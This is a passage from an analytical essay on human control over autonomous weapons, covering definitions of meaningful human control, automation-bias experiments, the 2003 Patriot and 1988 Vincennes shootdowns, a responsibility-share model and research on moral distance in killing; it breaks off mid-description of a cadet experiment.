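The TNO team also had eight soldiers work with simulated, unarmed robots in virtual reality. Some said human control was important but should not require them to approve many of the robots' activities. Participants also felt less in control when they didn't know what an out-of-sight robot was doing. The trial was small, but it suggests why soldiers might welcome limits set in advance and still find them insufficient.

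The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini are more sceptical of such limits. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they criticise the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which treats control at the planning stage as sufficient. They accept that it has some use against targets whose existence and position are known in advance, but not against targets that appear during a mission. Their example is the Harpy NG, a newer version of the radar-hunting Harpy that can search for up to nine hours. In that time, the enemy may drive a mobile radar from an empty field to the grounds of a school.

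Amoroso and Tamburrini also examine the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control. By this definition, a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur when they gave a certain order and would not occur when they withheld it. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the commander must then be confident that the battlefield still resembles the one they had in mind. Wood's comparison with a grenade is weakest here, because the thrower's information is a few seconds old when the grenade explodes, while the commander's may be nine hours old when a Harpy NG strikes. Wood accepts that precautions must increase with distance and delay, and Amoroso and Tamburrini allow that very tight limits on space and time might be enough. They might therefore agree with Wood about a ten-minute hunt in an empty desert but disagree about one that lasts all night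 over farmland.

At least one air force has found that limiting a weapon's search area is not enough. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could search for targets by itself, but only within an area the operator had designated. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

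Miller also raises an objection that better sensors would not answer. Chess has a fixed board and exact rules, but whether harm to civilians is proportionate depends partly on what is at stake in the battle, which can change during the mission. When the bridge collapsed, no civilian moved and no sensor reading changed, yet a risk that was acceptable at one o'clock may have become excessive. A weapon that nobody can recall would continue regardless. A supervised weapon is better in this respect if the supervisor hears about the bridge and has the authority to act, but a supervisor who sees only the drones' video has hardly any information beyond what their software receives.

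### Tracking and tracing

Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 without defining it in much detail. The Geneva experts now prefer "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suggests this is probably because some states found the older phrase too political. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They observe that being in the loop is not enough, since a person may only press a button by reflex when a light goes on, and they propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

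Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, calls the first "reason-tracking" and the second "world-tracking". A weapon that mistakes an excavator for a tank fails at world-tracking, while one that keeps hunting tanks after the reason for destroying them has gone fails at reason-tracking, even if it identifies every tank correctly.

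The tracing condition requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use properly understands the system's capabilities and possible effects, and can answer for them. If the valley commander approved the mission without knowing that the software confuses excavators with tanks, that approval would not satisfy the condition, though an engineer's knowledge might.

A weapon can meet one condition without the other. If a commander fully understands a drone but launches it with no radio link, the drone may satisfy tracing, but it cannot respond when the commander's reasons change. Another weapon might respond well to facts and new instructions even though nobody involved understands how it could go wrong.

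Wood thinks that tracking is too strict a requirement for control. In Wood's example, the owner of a thermostat controls an office's temperature by setting it, although the thermostat cannot respond to the fact that a visiting colleague will fall ill in the cold. If the owner forgets the visit, the owner is at fault but still had control. Wood adds that international law does not require weapons to respond to reasons. But the thermostat example works because the owner knew about the visit. If the colleague arrives unannounced when it is too late for anyone to change the setting, the owner has forgotten nothing, and the room stays cold against the owner's wishes.

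Longo applies the condition to people and machines together, which also makes it look less demanding. The thermostat doesn't need to detect illness if somebody can reach the dial. Likewise, a supervised weapon could satisfy tracking through its supervisor, as long as that person has the necessary information and enough time. Longo assigns other work to people further from the screen. Engineers must design displays that show how uncertain the software's outputs are, commanders must set objectives and acceptable risks, and the organisation must train its staff and review what they do.

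### Matching control to the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard of control for all weapons. In their view, people must always be able to prevent a malfunction from killing civilians, remain open to prosecution for war crimes, and make the moral decisions about life and death themselves. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A weapon that loiters, learns or flies in a swarm is less predictable and needs more. They adapt a scale of five levels from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

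| Division of work | When they would allow it |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| Software selects a target and a person must approve it | If states agree, for targets that people chose during planning, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it | If states agree, for purely defensive use against objects such as shells and missiles |
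| Nobody is involved after activation | Not allowed, unless limits on space and time are extremely tight |

By default, a person must choose each target, and even having a person approve targets that the software selects requires an internationally agreed exception. The default would apply to the attack in the valley because it is offensive, the tanks have crews and civilians may be near. The need for international agreement is the scheme's weak point because, in a body that works by consensus, one hostile government could refuse an exception for another country's missile defences. This gives countries that rely on such defences a reason to reject the whole scheme.

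If states adopted Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, they would mostly confine supervised weapons to shooting down missiles and other targets with nobody on board. Soldiers have little reason to feel guilty about destroying a missile. The argument that supervision spares them guilt matters most for attacks on people, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would not allow supervised weapons to carry out.

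## How much a supervisor can change

The argument that supervision spares soldiers guilt depends on a person on the loop deciding less than a person in it. In one sense this is true, since only a person in the loop has to act for the weapon to attack. But people also decide an outcome to the extent that a different judgment would have changed it, and by that measure a person on the loop can decide as much as a person in it. An analyst who approves every target the software proposes has no more effect on who dies than a supervisor who never touches the stop button. A rested supervisor with clear pictures and a minute to study them may prevent more wrongful deaths than a tired analyst who has ten seconds to approve or refuse.

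### Time, attention and automation bias

To stop a mistaken attack, a supervisor has to notice it, look at the evidence, decide and press the button before the weapon strikes. In the earlier example of twenty vehicles on a road, the supervisor had no time to look at most of them. Overlapping attacks make the problem worse than that example suggests, because a supervisor who turns from one screen to another has to work out afresh what is happening there while the countdown on the other attack keeps running.

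More time solves only part of the problem, because people are bad at watching for rare events. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts late in their watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a hand tick round a blank clock face for two hours and report the few times it jumped two steps at once. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour.

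The supervisor of a reliable weapon rarely encounters a mistake. If the software picks a wrong target once in 500 attacks and a supervisor watches 50 attacks per shift, the supervisor will encounter a mistake about once every ten shifts. If engineers make the software ten times better, that becomes once every hundred shifts, and the supervisor has even less reason to expect a mistake on any given shift. The total number of mistakes falls, but the supervisor probably catches a smaller proportion of them.

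People who only monitor a machine also lose track of what it is doing, and their skills fade. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, although the supervisors it affects here are described as "on the loop". It makes Miller's requirement that an operator be able to take over from a malfunctioning weapon harder to meet, because the operator would have to do so without warning, out of practice, and with a poor grasp of how the situation arose.

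Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can affect even an attentive supervisor. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. With a supervised weapon, these errors are hard to tell apart. A supervisor who lets a drone hit an excavator may have looked at the picture and agreed that it was a tank, or may not have looked at all, and the log will record only that nobody pressed the button to stop the strike.

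Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Psychologists have found that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Supervisors who share that attitude will be slower to interfere with an attack already under way.

Some limits come from the organisation. Longo warns that operators may remain formally responsible while losing the practical conditions for interrupting or disagreeing with the machine, for instance when legal accountability is presented to them as one more dashboard prompt to confirm. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* focuses on how people work with military AI and rejects the common belief that its main risks lie in the technology itself.

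### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily a machine can get people to abandon their own judgment. Participants played someone directing an armed drone. They saw eight grey aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and participants could keep or change theirs before choosing whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the experimenters first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

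The robot's advice was worthless because it contradicted the participant in half of the twelve rounds, regardless of who was right. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its advice was random and never learned whether their answers were correct.

| | Students in a laboratory | American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
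| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, a talking humanoid changed people's minds in 67.9% of disagreements, compared with 65.1% for a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. People who considered the robot intelligent changed their minds more often, which suggests they trusted its competence and were not merely being polite.

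The participants were unsure from the start, rating their confidence at about 55 out of 100 on average, and they had nothing to check their memory against. Someone in that position who thinks the adviser is more capable has good reason to switch. The experiment mainly suggests that a person without independent evidence is a weak safeguard, even when that person makes the final decision to fire. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task does not resemble real target identification and that they tested no soldiers. They also found that participants were more reluctant to abandon a judgment of "civilian" than a judgment of "enemy", so people may resist bad advice to kill somewhat better than bad advice to hold fire.

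Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a much larger sample and a task that people could often check for themselves. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described this adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training, and randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

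Participants changed their first answer 23% of the time. Since the recommendation often matched that answer, the rate among people it contradicted was probably higher. Among people who received AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but not enough to see its limits. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, while those with a perfect score switched 18% of the time. Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, though, because people should change a wrong answer when they get good advice.

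Kahn and colleagues studied responses to bad advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates from a statistical model were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

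This is encouraging for armed forces, though it does not establish that military training was the cause. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public. The result held after a statistical adjustment for this gap. But the public had answered in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets were volunteers at a selective academy who had not yet commanded anyone. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a serious problem. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it counts everyone who did not switch and, judging by the number of trials, seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

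The cadets' results fit a wider pattern. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the tasks and earned more by finishing quickly. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and three of the nine found much weaker evidence of bias under similar conditions. An experienced analyst with a clear picture may therefore resist a machine's mistakes fairly well, and the rates in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments may be closer to what happens when the picture is poor and the analyst has to guess.

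In all these military experiments, participants had to give a final answer themselves, and none faced a weapon that would fire unless they stopped it. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people in the loop than about people on the loop. They also weaken the assumption that a person who approves an attack has made the decision themselves.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects. On 22 March 2003, three days into the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry.

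The Tornado had just begun its descent when a symbol on the battery crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was heading straight for them. The crew sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

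The inquiry attributed this to several factors rather than to one careless operator. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The army had trained its Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and lacked full information about the air traffic around them. They also had not loaded the codes for one of the identification signals that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The inquiry also criticised the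 route and the instructions the airmen had to follow. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

The inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors, meaning that the battery was working without a proper link to its headquarters. There was a human in the loop, since the crew launched the missile themselves, but their approval added almost nothing to what the software had concluded. A minute would have been long enough to get a second opinion if they had had someone to ask. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have taken nerve, because they believed the aircraft was a missile about to hit them.

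Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American pilot flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The two batteries' reports may have looked like independent confirmation, even though batteries running the same software can make the same mistake. US Central Command's published summary said the command centre, believing it had to act fast, ordered the targeted battery to launch status. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the summary did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the aircraft.

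According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the officer in the command centre ordered the battery to make its launchers ready, but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. On this account, the people involved were on the loop, and they lost their last chance to prevent the attack by giving an order they thought was only preparation. People therefore had to approve the attack in one Patriot case and only supervised it in the other, but their judgment failed to correct the software in both. Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

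### The USS Vincennes in 1988

The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* made nearly the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, warned it repeatedly by radio, and got no answer. The captain then gave permission to fire, and two missiles brought the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

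*Vincennes* carried the Aegis system, and a person had to approve the launch. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, however, found that the system's recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. The system did not label it an airliner, so the crew had to put the information together themselves. Several of them reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and picking up speed. One operator also linked it to a military code, which had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

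Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that its data had been correct. His report attributed the error to stress, fixation on a single task, and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while also directing a gun battle. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action and said Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly over a battle. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, assigned Iran the main responsibility. He also wanted changes to the ship's large displays, which did not show an aircraft's altitude. Seeing it would have corrected the crew, so it is hard to blame the error only on their distortion of the data.

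Telling operators to be more sceptical of their equipment might have saved the Tornado in Kuwait, where people believed a machine that was wrong. It would not have saved the airliner, because the crew of *Vincennes* misread equipment that was right. A second source of information, such as a link to headquarters or a person assigned only to check the aircraft's altitude, could have helped in both cases. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which uses army and navy air defence as one of its case studies, argues that training, design and procedures can reduce such errors.

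The cases also differ in how much the people decided. The Patriot crew acted on the software's classification, while the captain of *Vincennes* and the men reporting to him reached their own conclusion. Both cases had a human in the loop, so we can't tell from the form of control how much the people decided.

Such errors also occur with newer equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after the Houthis attacked with drones and missiles earlier than the crew had expected. Both aviators survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

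### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

Engineers have tried to measure how much a person contributes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) bases its measure on how well the machine's recommendations predict the attacks. If they predict every attack, the person has added nothing, and if they don't help predict the attacks at all, the person has determined everything.

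They measure uncertainty as entropy, a quantity from information theory. For an event that happens with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain event has an entropy of 0. An event with a 2% chance has an entropy of about 0.14, since you would rarely be wrong in predicting that it won't happen. The person's share is then

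share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z),

where Z is whether the weapon attacks an object and Y is the machine's output. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the attack, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known.

Suppose the machine marks half of all objects for attack, the weapon never attacks an unmarked object, and a supervisor overrides 2% of the marked attacks. There is no remaining uncertainty about whether the weapon will attack an unmarked object. The uncertainty for a marked object is H(0.02), or 0.141, so the average over all objects is 0.071. The weapon attacks 49% of all objects, and dividing 0.071 by H(0.49), which is almost exactly 1, gives the supervisor a share of about 0.07. If the supervisor overrides 30% of marked attacks, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.441, the weapon attacks 35% of all objects, and H(0.35) is 0.934, so the share rises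 to about 0.47.

The formula has no term for who has to press a button. An analyst who approves 98% of marked targets has the same share, 0.07, as a supervisor who stops 2% of them. Douer and Meyer conclude that, if one ignores time, a person in the loop and a person on the loop can have the same share, and that the difference between them is "not always as substantial as commonly perceived".

Time matters in war, however, and the example changes a good deal when it runs short. Suppose the person who would reject 30% of marked objects has time to look at only one in five. If the weapon attacks unless this person overrides it, the overrides fall to 6% of marked objects and the share drops to 0.16. If the weapon needs approval, it attacks only the 14% that the person has looked at and accepted, and the share is 0.80. Part of that 0.80 is due to chance, because it depends on which objects the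 person happened to reach. Still, as in the example of the twenty vehicles, a supervisor decides less than an approver when targets arrive too fast to judge, but not necessarily otherwise.

Douer and Meyer also calculated the share for an ideally rational person who combines the machine's output with separate evidence. The share depends mainly on how well the machine tells targets from other objects compared with the person. If the machine is more than twice as good by their measure, the person's share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. If they are equally good, the share is between 40% and 60% when both are accurate and between 60% and 80% when both are poor. A rational person also relies less on a machine whose designers had different priorities. Someone who cares far more than the designers about sparing civilians may have a share of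 40% to 50% even though the machine is much better at identifying targets.

Better software will therefore tend to reduce the person's share under either arrangement. Douer and Meyer worry that armed forces will then keep people in the loop only to satisfy a rule, and that those people will blame themselves, or face legal liability, for outcomes they barely influenced.

The model assumes that the person, the machine and the surroundings behave consistently over time, but crews learn and enemies adapt. The calculations also assume that the person knows how good the machine is, which the experiments on overtrust give little reason to expect. The real share could be lower than calculated if people trust the machine too much, or higher if they trust it too little.

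A high share does not necessarily reflect good judgment, either. If the machine marks 500 of 1,000 objects for attack, ten of them wrongly, a supervisor who examines all 500 and stops only the ten mistaken attacks has performed perfectly, but has a share of 0.07. A supervisor who stops 150 of the attacks at random prevents an average of three mistaken ones, but has a share of 0.47. The share measures how far the outcomes depart from the machine's recommendations, so rightly agreeing with the machine does not raise it.

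For the same reason, the share does not measure blame. The perfect supervisor looked at every target and could have stopped any attack, so a low share does not clear them of responsibility for the 490 deaths. A supervisor who was asleep would have a share of zero and might be seriously to blame. The share is also an average over many attacks and is not defined for a single one. Even if the Patriot crew's share over the whole war was tiny, that would not settle whether they should have waited before firing at the Tornado.

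## Moral distance and the decision to kill

Moral distance is whatever makes a killing feel less like one's own act or its victim seem less like a person. People's feelings about their part in an attack can be much weaker or stronger than its size would suggest, and even a tiny part can trouble someone for years. Moral distance changes only these feelings, so it does not make anyone less culpable. The claim that supervision spares soldiers guilt is largely that the machine creates moral distance between soldier and victim, so the soldier feels the death less.

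### Sight, causation and decision

Moral distance has at least three components: how much a person sees of the victim, how directly the person causes the death, and whether the person makes the decision to kill. Writers on remote warfare often treat these as one thing, but they can vary independently. An artillery gunner fires the shell that kills, but usually does not see the people it hits and did not choose them. A general who orders a raid and watches it on video decided on the deaths and sees them, but does not fire a weapon. A member of a firing squad sees the prisoner and pulls the trigger, but a court made the decision to kill.

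| | Sight of the victim | Causing the death | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifleman | Often a face or body, at long range only a figure | Pulls the trigger | Usually chooses whom to shoot, within orders |
| Bomber crew in 1945 | A city and smoke | Flies there and releases the bombs | Carries out a decision that commanders made |
| Drone pilot | Close video, often for hours before and after | Releases a missile from thousands of kilometres away | Shares the decision with a commander, analysts and lawyers |
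| On-the-loop supervisor | Anything from close video to a symbol on a map | Lets the machine's attack go ahead | May have set the limits beforehand, and can stop the attack |

These four cannot be put in a single order from near to far, because a drone pilot sits much further from the victim than a bomber crew did, yet sees far more of the victim. The supervisor's position varies the most. What supervisors see depends on the display, and how much they have decided depends on whether they set the weapon's limits themselves or took over a shift from someone who did. Causation is the only thing that always changes when a person moves from approval to supervision, because the death no longer requires them to do anything at that moment.

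An armed force could increase moral distance by hiding the victim, for instance by showing the supervisor a map with symbols instead of video. But a supervisor who sees only a tank symbol cannot notice that the vehicle is really an excavator. The video that lets supervisors catch such mistakes also shows them the people they are about to let die, which makes good oversight harder on their conscience.

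### Grossman on the resistance to killing

Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and military psychologist, gives the best-known account of distance and killing in *On Killing* (1995). He argues that most people have a powerful resistance to killing another human being, and that distance is one of the things that can overcome it. The book is required reading at the FBI Academy and part of the curriculum at West Point, according to *Killing for Their Country* (Engen, 2023).

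Part of this distance is physical. In passages that the blog Isegoria reproduces, Grossman claims that many soldiers who met an enemy at close range did not fire, that far fewer held back when they could throw a grenade or shoot from further away, and that refusals among artillery and high-altitude bomber crews were extremely rare. Grossman thinks seeing the victim's face matters a great deal, and cites Israeli research which found that captors were more likely to kill hostages who wore hoods or blindfolds. But captors who already mean to kill a hostage may cover the person's face first, which could also explain the finding.

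The rest is emotional distance, which has four forms in Grossman's account. Cultural distance comes from racial and ethnic differences, and social distance from a lifetime of regarding some class of people as less than human. Moral distance is the conviction that one's own side is in the right and may take revenge. Mechanical distance comes from a screen, a thermal sight or some other device between killer and victim. Grossman's "moral distance" is much narrower than the usual sense of the term and does not depend on remoteness, so even a soldier with a bayonet can have a great deal of it. Mechanical distance is the form most relevant to autonomous weapons, although Grossman's examples are devices that change what soldiers see rather than machines that choose whom to attack.

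Historians dispute the evidence for soldiers' resistance to killing. Grossman relied heavily on S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical action. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller argued that Marshall had probably never collected the figures. Engen studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers completed during the Second World War and found little sign of men who would not shoot.

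Even if Grossman is right about who refused to fire, factors other than distance may explain the refusals. An infantryman who shoots draws fire in return, and often has no visible target. A gun crew works behind the front as a team, and everyone would notice if one member stopped loading. Soldiers farther from the enemy also tend to be safer and to have more company, so the pattern of refusals cannot show how much distance affects the willingness to fire.

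### Coeckelbergh on screens and faces

In *Drones, information technology, and distance*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2013) treats distance as a problem of knowledge. Aristotle held that people are responsible for an act only if nobody forced them to do it and they knew what they were doing. Coeckelbergh doubts that people who kill from far away fully know what they are doing, because he thinks full knowledge includes being able to imagine oneself in the victim's place. Two people fighting hand to hand see, hear and smell each other, and each can tell that the other feels pain. The crew that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima saw a blinding light and a mushroom cloud and felt the shock wave, but did not see the explosion kill some 70,000 people.

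A screen can make this ignorance worse. By the time a drone pilot sees someone, other people may already have put that person on a list. The pilot then sees a target, perhaps only as a dot or some data, rather than a person who may or may not deserve to die. On this reasoning, drone pilots would be among the most morally distant killers in history.

Coeckelbergh then argues that the drones' cameras partly undo the effect. Crews spend most of their time watching, sometimes following the same person for days or months. They see people play with their children, imagine what their lives are like, and watch relatives mourn after the strike. Mike Weaver, an officer who had flown F-15 fighters, told a journalist that combat by drone was "more up close and personal". Coeckelbergh calls this "empathic bridging" and thinks it makes killing harder, but admits that it doesn't seem to stop crews from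 firing. The evidence for it is thin, because it comes from press interviews, several of them with serving officers who had a reason to reject comparisons between their work and a video game.

Coeckelbergh discusses only aircraft that people control throughout. With a supervised weapon, software would do most of the watching. In the earlier example of drones hunting tanks on a valley road, the analyst sees each vehicle for thirty seconds, long enough to recognise a tank but not to learn anything about its crew. Supervisors may therefore lack the long acquaintance with a victim that drone pilots describe, which is one of the things that could make them hesitate.

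### Bandura's moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura tried to explain how people can do harm that their own standards forbid without condemning themselves. He called this moral disengagement and described eight mechanisms. People may justify the act by a worthy purpose, give it a harmless name, or compare it with something worse. They may hold an authority responsible (displacement of responsibility) or spread responsibility over a group until nobody feels much of it (diffusion of responsibility). They may also play down the consequences, regard the victims as less than human, or blame the victims.

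Supervised weapons make some forms of moral disengagement easier. A supervisor can displace responsibility onto the software that selected the target or the commander who set the limits. Responsibility also diffuses easily when an analyst, a commander, an operator and a team of engineers have each contributed. But soldiers can disengage without a machine or physical distance. In *Avstand og nærhet som militæretisk utfordring* ("Distance and closeness as a challenge in military ethics"), Waaler, Berntsen and colleagues (2018) drew on interviews with 17 Norwegian and 11 Swedish soldiers who had combat experience in Afghanistan, and concluded that psychological distance mattered at least as much as physical distance.

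Most of these soldiers hardly mentioned Afghans, or spoke of them only in general terms, although they had served in the country and showed no hostility towards its people. The few who had worked closely with Afghans, some as advisers to Afghan officers, cared much more about what happened to them. The researchers attribute this distance partly to measures to protect the troops. In 2007 the Norwegians moved their camp from the middle of the town of Meymaneh to an airstrip, and they later stopped letting in even Afghan cleaners.

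During missions the soldiers talked of taking out a target rather than killing a Taliban fighter, but they spoke more plainly when off duty. Waaler and colleagues think the technical language helped them keep strong feelings away while they worked. If so, soldiers can create moral distance when they need it and give it up afterwards, without help from a weapon's designers. The researchers found their interviewees by asking soldiers to suggest others, so the group may have been rather like-minded. They warn against assuming that closeness makes people behave well, since some of the most brutal abuses in war happen face to face.

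### Experiments on remoteness and orders

In 2017, the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested the effect of remoteness directly, using a fake machine that participants believed would kill ladybirds. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that people in the same room as the insects chose to kill fewer than people who operated the machine remotely. Among the remote participants, it made no significant difference whether they thought the machine was in another room or another state. Rutchick and colleagues concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance.

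That fits what drone crews report, and suggests that moving a pilot from a base near the front to one in Nevada may add little moral distance. But killing insects is very different from killing people. Nobody ordered the participants to kill, and the insects posed no threat to anyone. The participants also all made the decision and worked the machine themselves, so the experiment did not test the effect of handing over the decision or the act.

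In a variant of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 92.5% of participants obeyed to the end when they only watched somebody else give the electric shocks, compared with 65% when they gave the shocks themselves. The psychologist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues have studied what happens when one person decides and another acts. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) used real shocks and had 36 women in groups of three take turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent chose sixty times whether to give the victim a painful shock, earning five cents for each one, while the commander looked on. In the other, the commander decided each time and gave the agent the order, and both earned the money.

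Besides asking how responsible the participants felt, the researchers measured their sense of agency, the experience of causing something by one's own action. Each key press produced a tone after a fraction of a second, and participants estimated the delay. People tend to perceive a shorter delay when they have acted voluntarily, so psychologists treat longer estimates as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

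| Role | Felt responsibility | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses freely and presses the key | 89% | 437 ms |
| Presses the key under orders | 41% | 487 ms |
| Gives the orders while another person presses the key | 81.5% | 477 ms |
| Watches another person choose and press the key | Not asked | 475 ms |

When asked, commanders said they felt about as responsible as people who had chosen and acted alone. But their estimates of the delay were no different from those they made as onlookers. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders said they felt responsible because they knew they should, without quite feeling it. Another possible explanation is that commanders only spoke their orders and did not press anything. In a second experiment, with 33 other women, commanders gave their orders by pressing a key, and their estimates still did not depend on whether the agent had to obey.

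Whether giving orders makes people crueller is less clear. In the first experiment, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than they gave as free agents (29.2). In the second, they ordered fewer (31.3) than they gave (36.3). The researchers' explanation, which they had not predicted, is that victims in the second experiment could not tell who had made the decision, so agents could hide behind the commander. If that is right, it matters for weapons that leave few records of who or what chose a target.

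The commander's role resembles that of an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon, except that the weapon cannot share the feeling of responsibility. In the second experiment, commanders rated their responsibility at 90% when the agent carried out their orders, but at 64% when a computer passed on a random order regardless of which key they had pressed. People may likewise feel less responsible for a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict, although launching such a weapon could make them more culpable.

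These volunteers were civilians, and orders may affect soldiers differently. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment with military personnel. As usual, civilian students had a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. Junior cadets and privates showed no such drop, but only because their sense of agency was already weak when they were free to choose. Senior cadets, who were close to becoming officers, resembled the civilians. The study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training, so it cannot establish that the training caused these differences. Still, a private supervising a weapon may feel less agency over an attack than an officer would, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

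### Experiments on machine advice and delegation

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), Salatino, Prével and colleagues asked 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to act as drone operators. The cadets saw a grid showing groups of ten allied soldiers and, in most rounds, one enemy. If they left the enemy alone, five allies would die. If they attacked, they might kill allies nearby. For instance, with 20 allies in range and a 40% chance of hitting them, an attack would kill eight allies on average, so holding fire was the less deadly choice.

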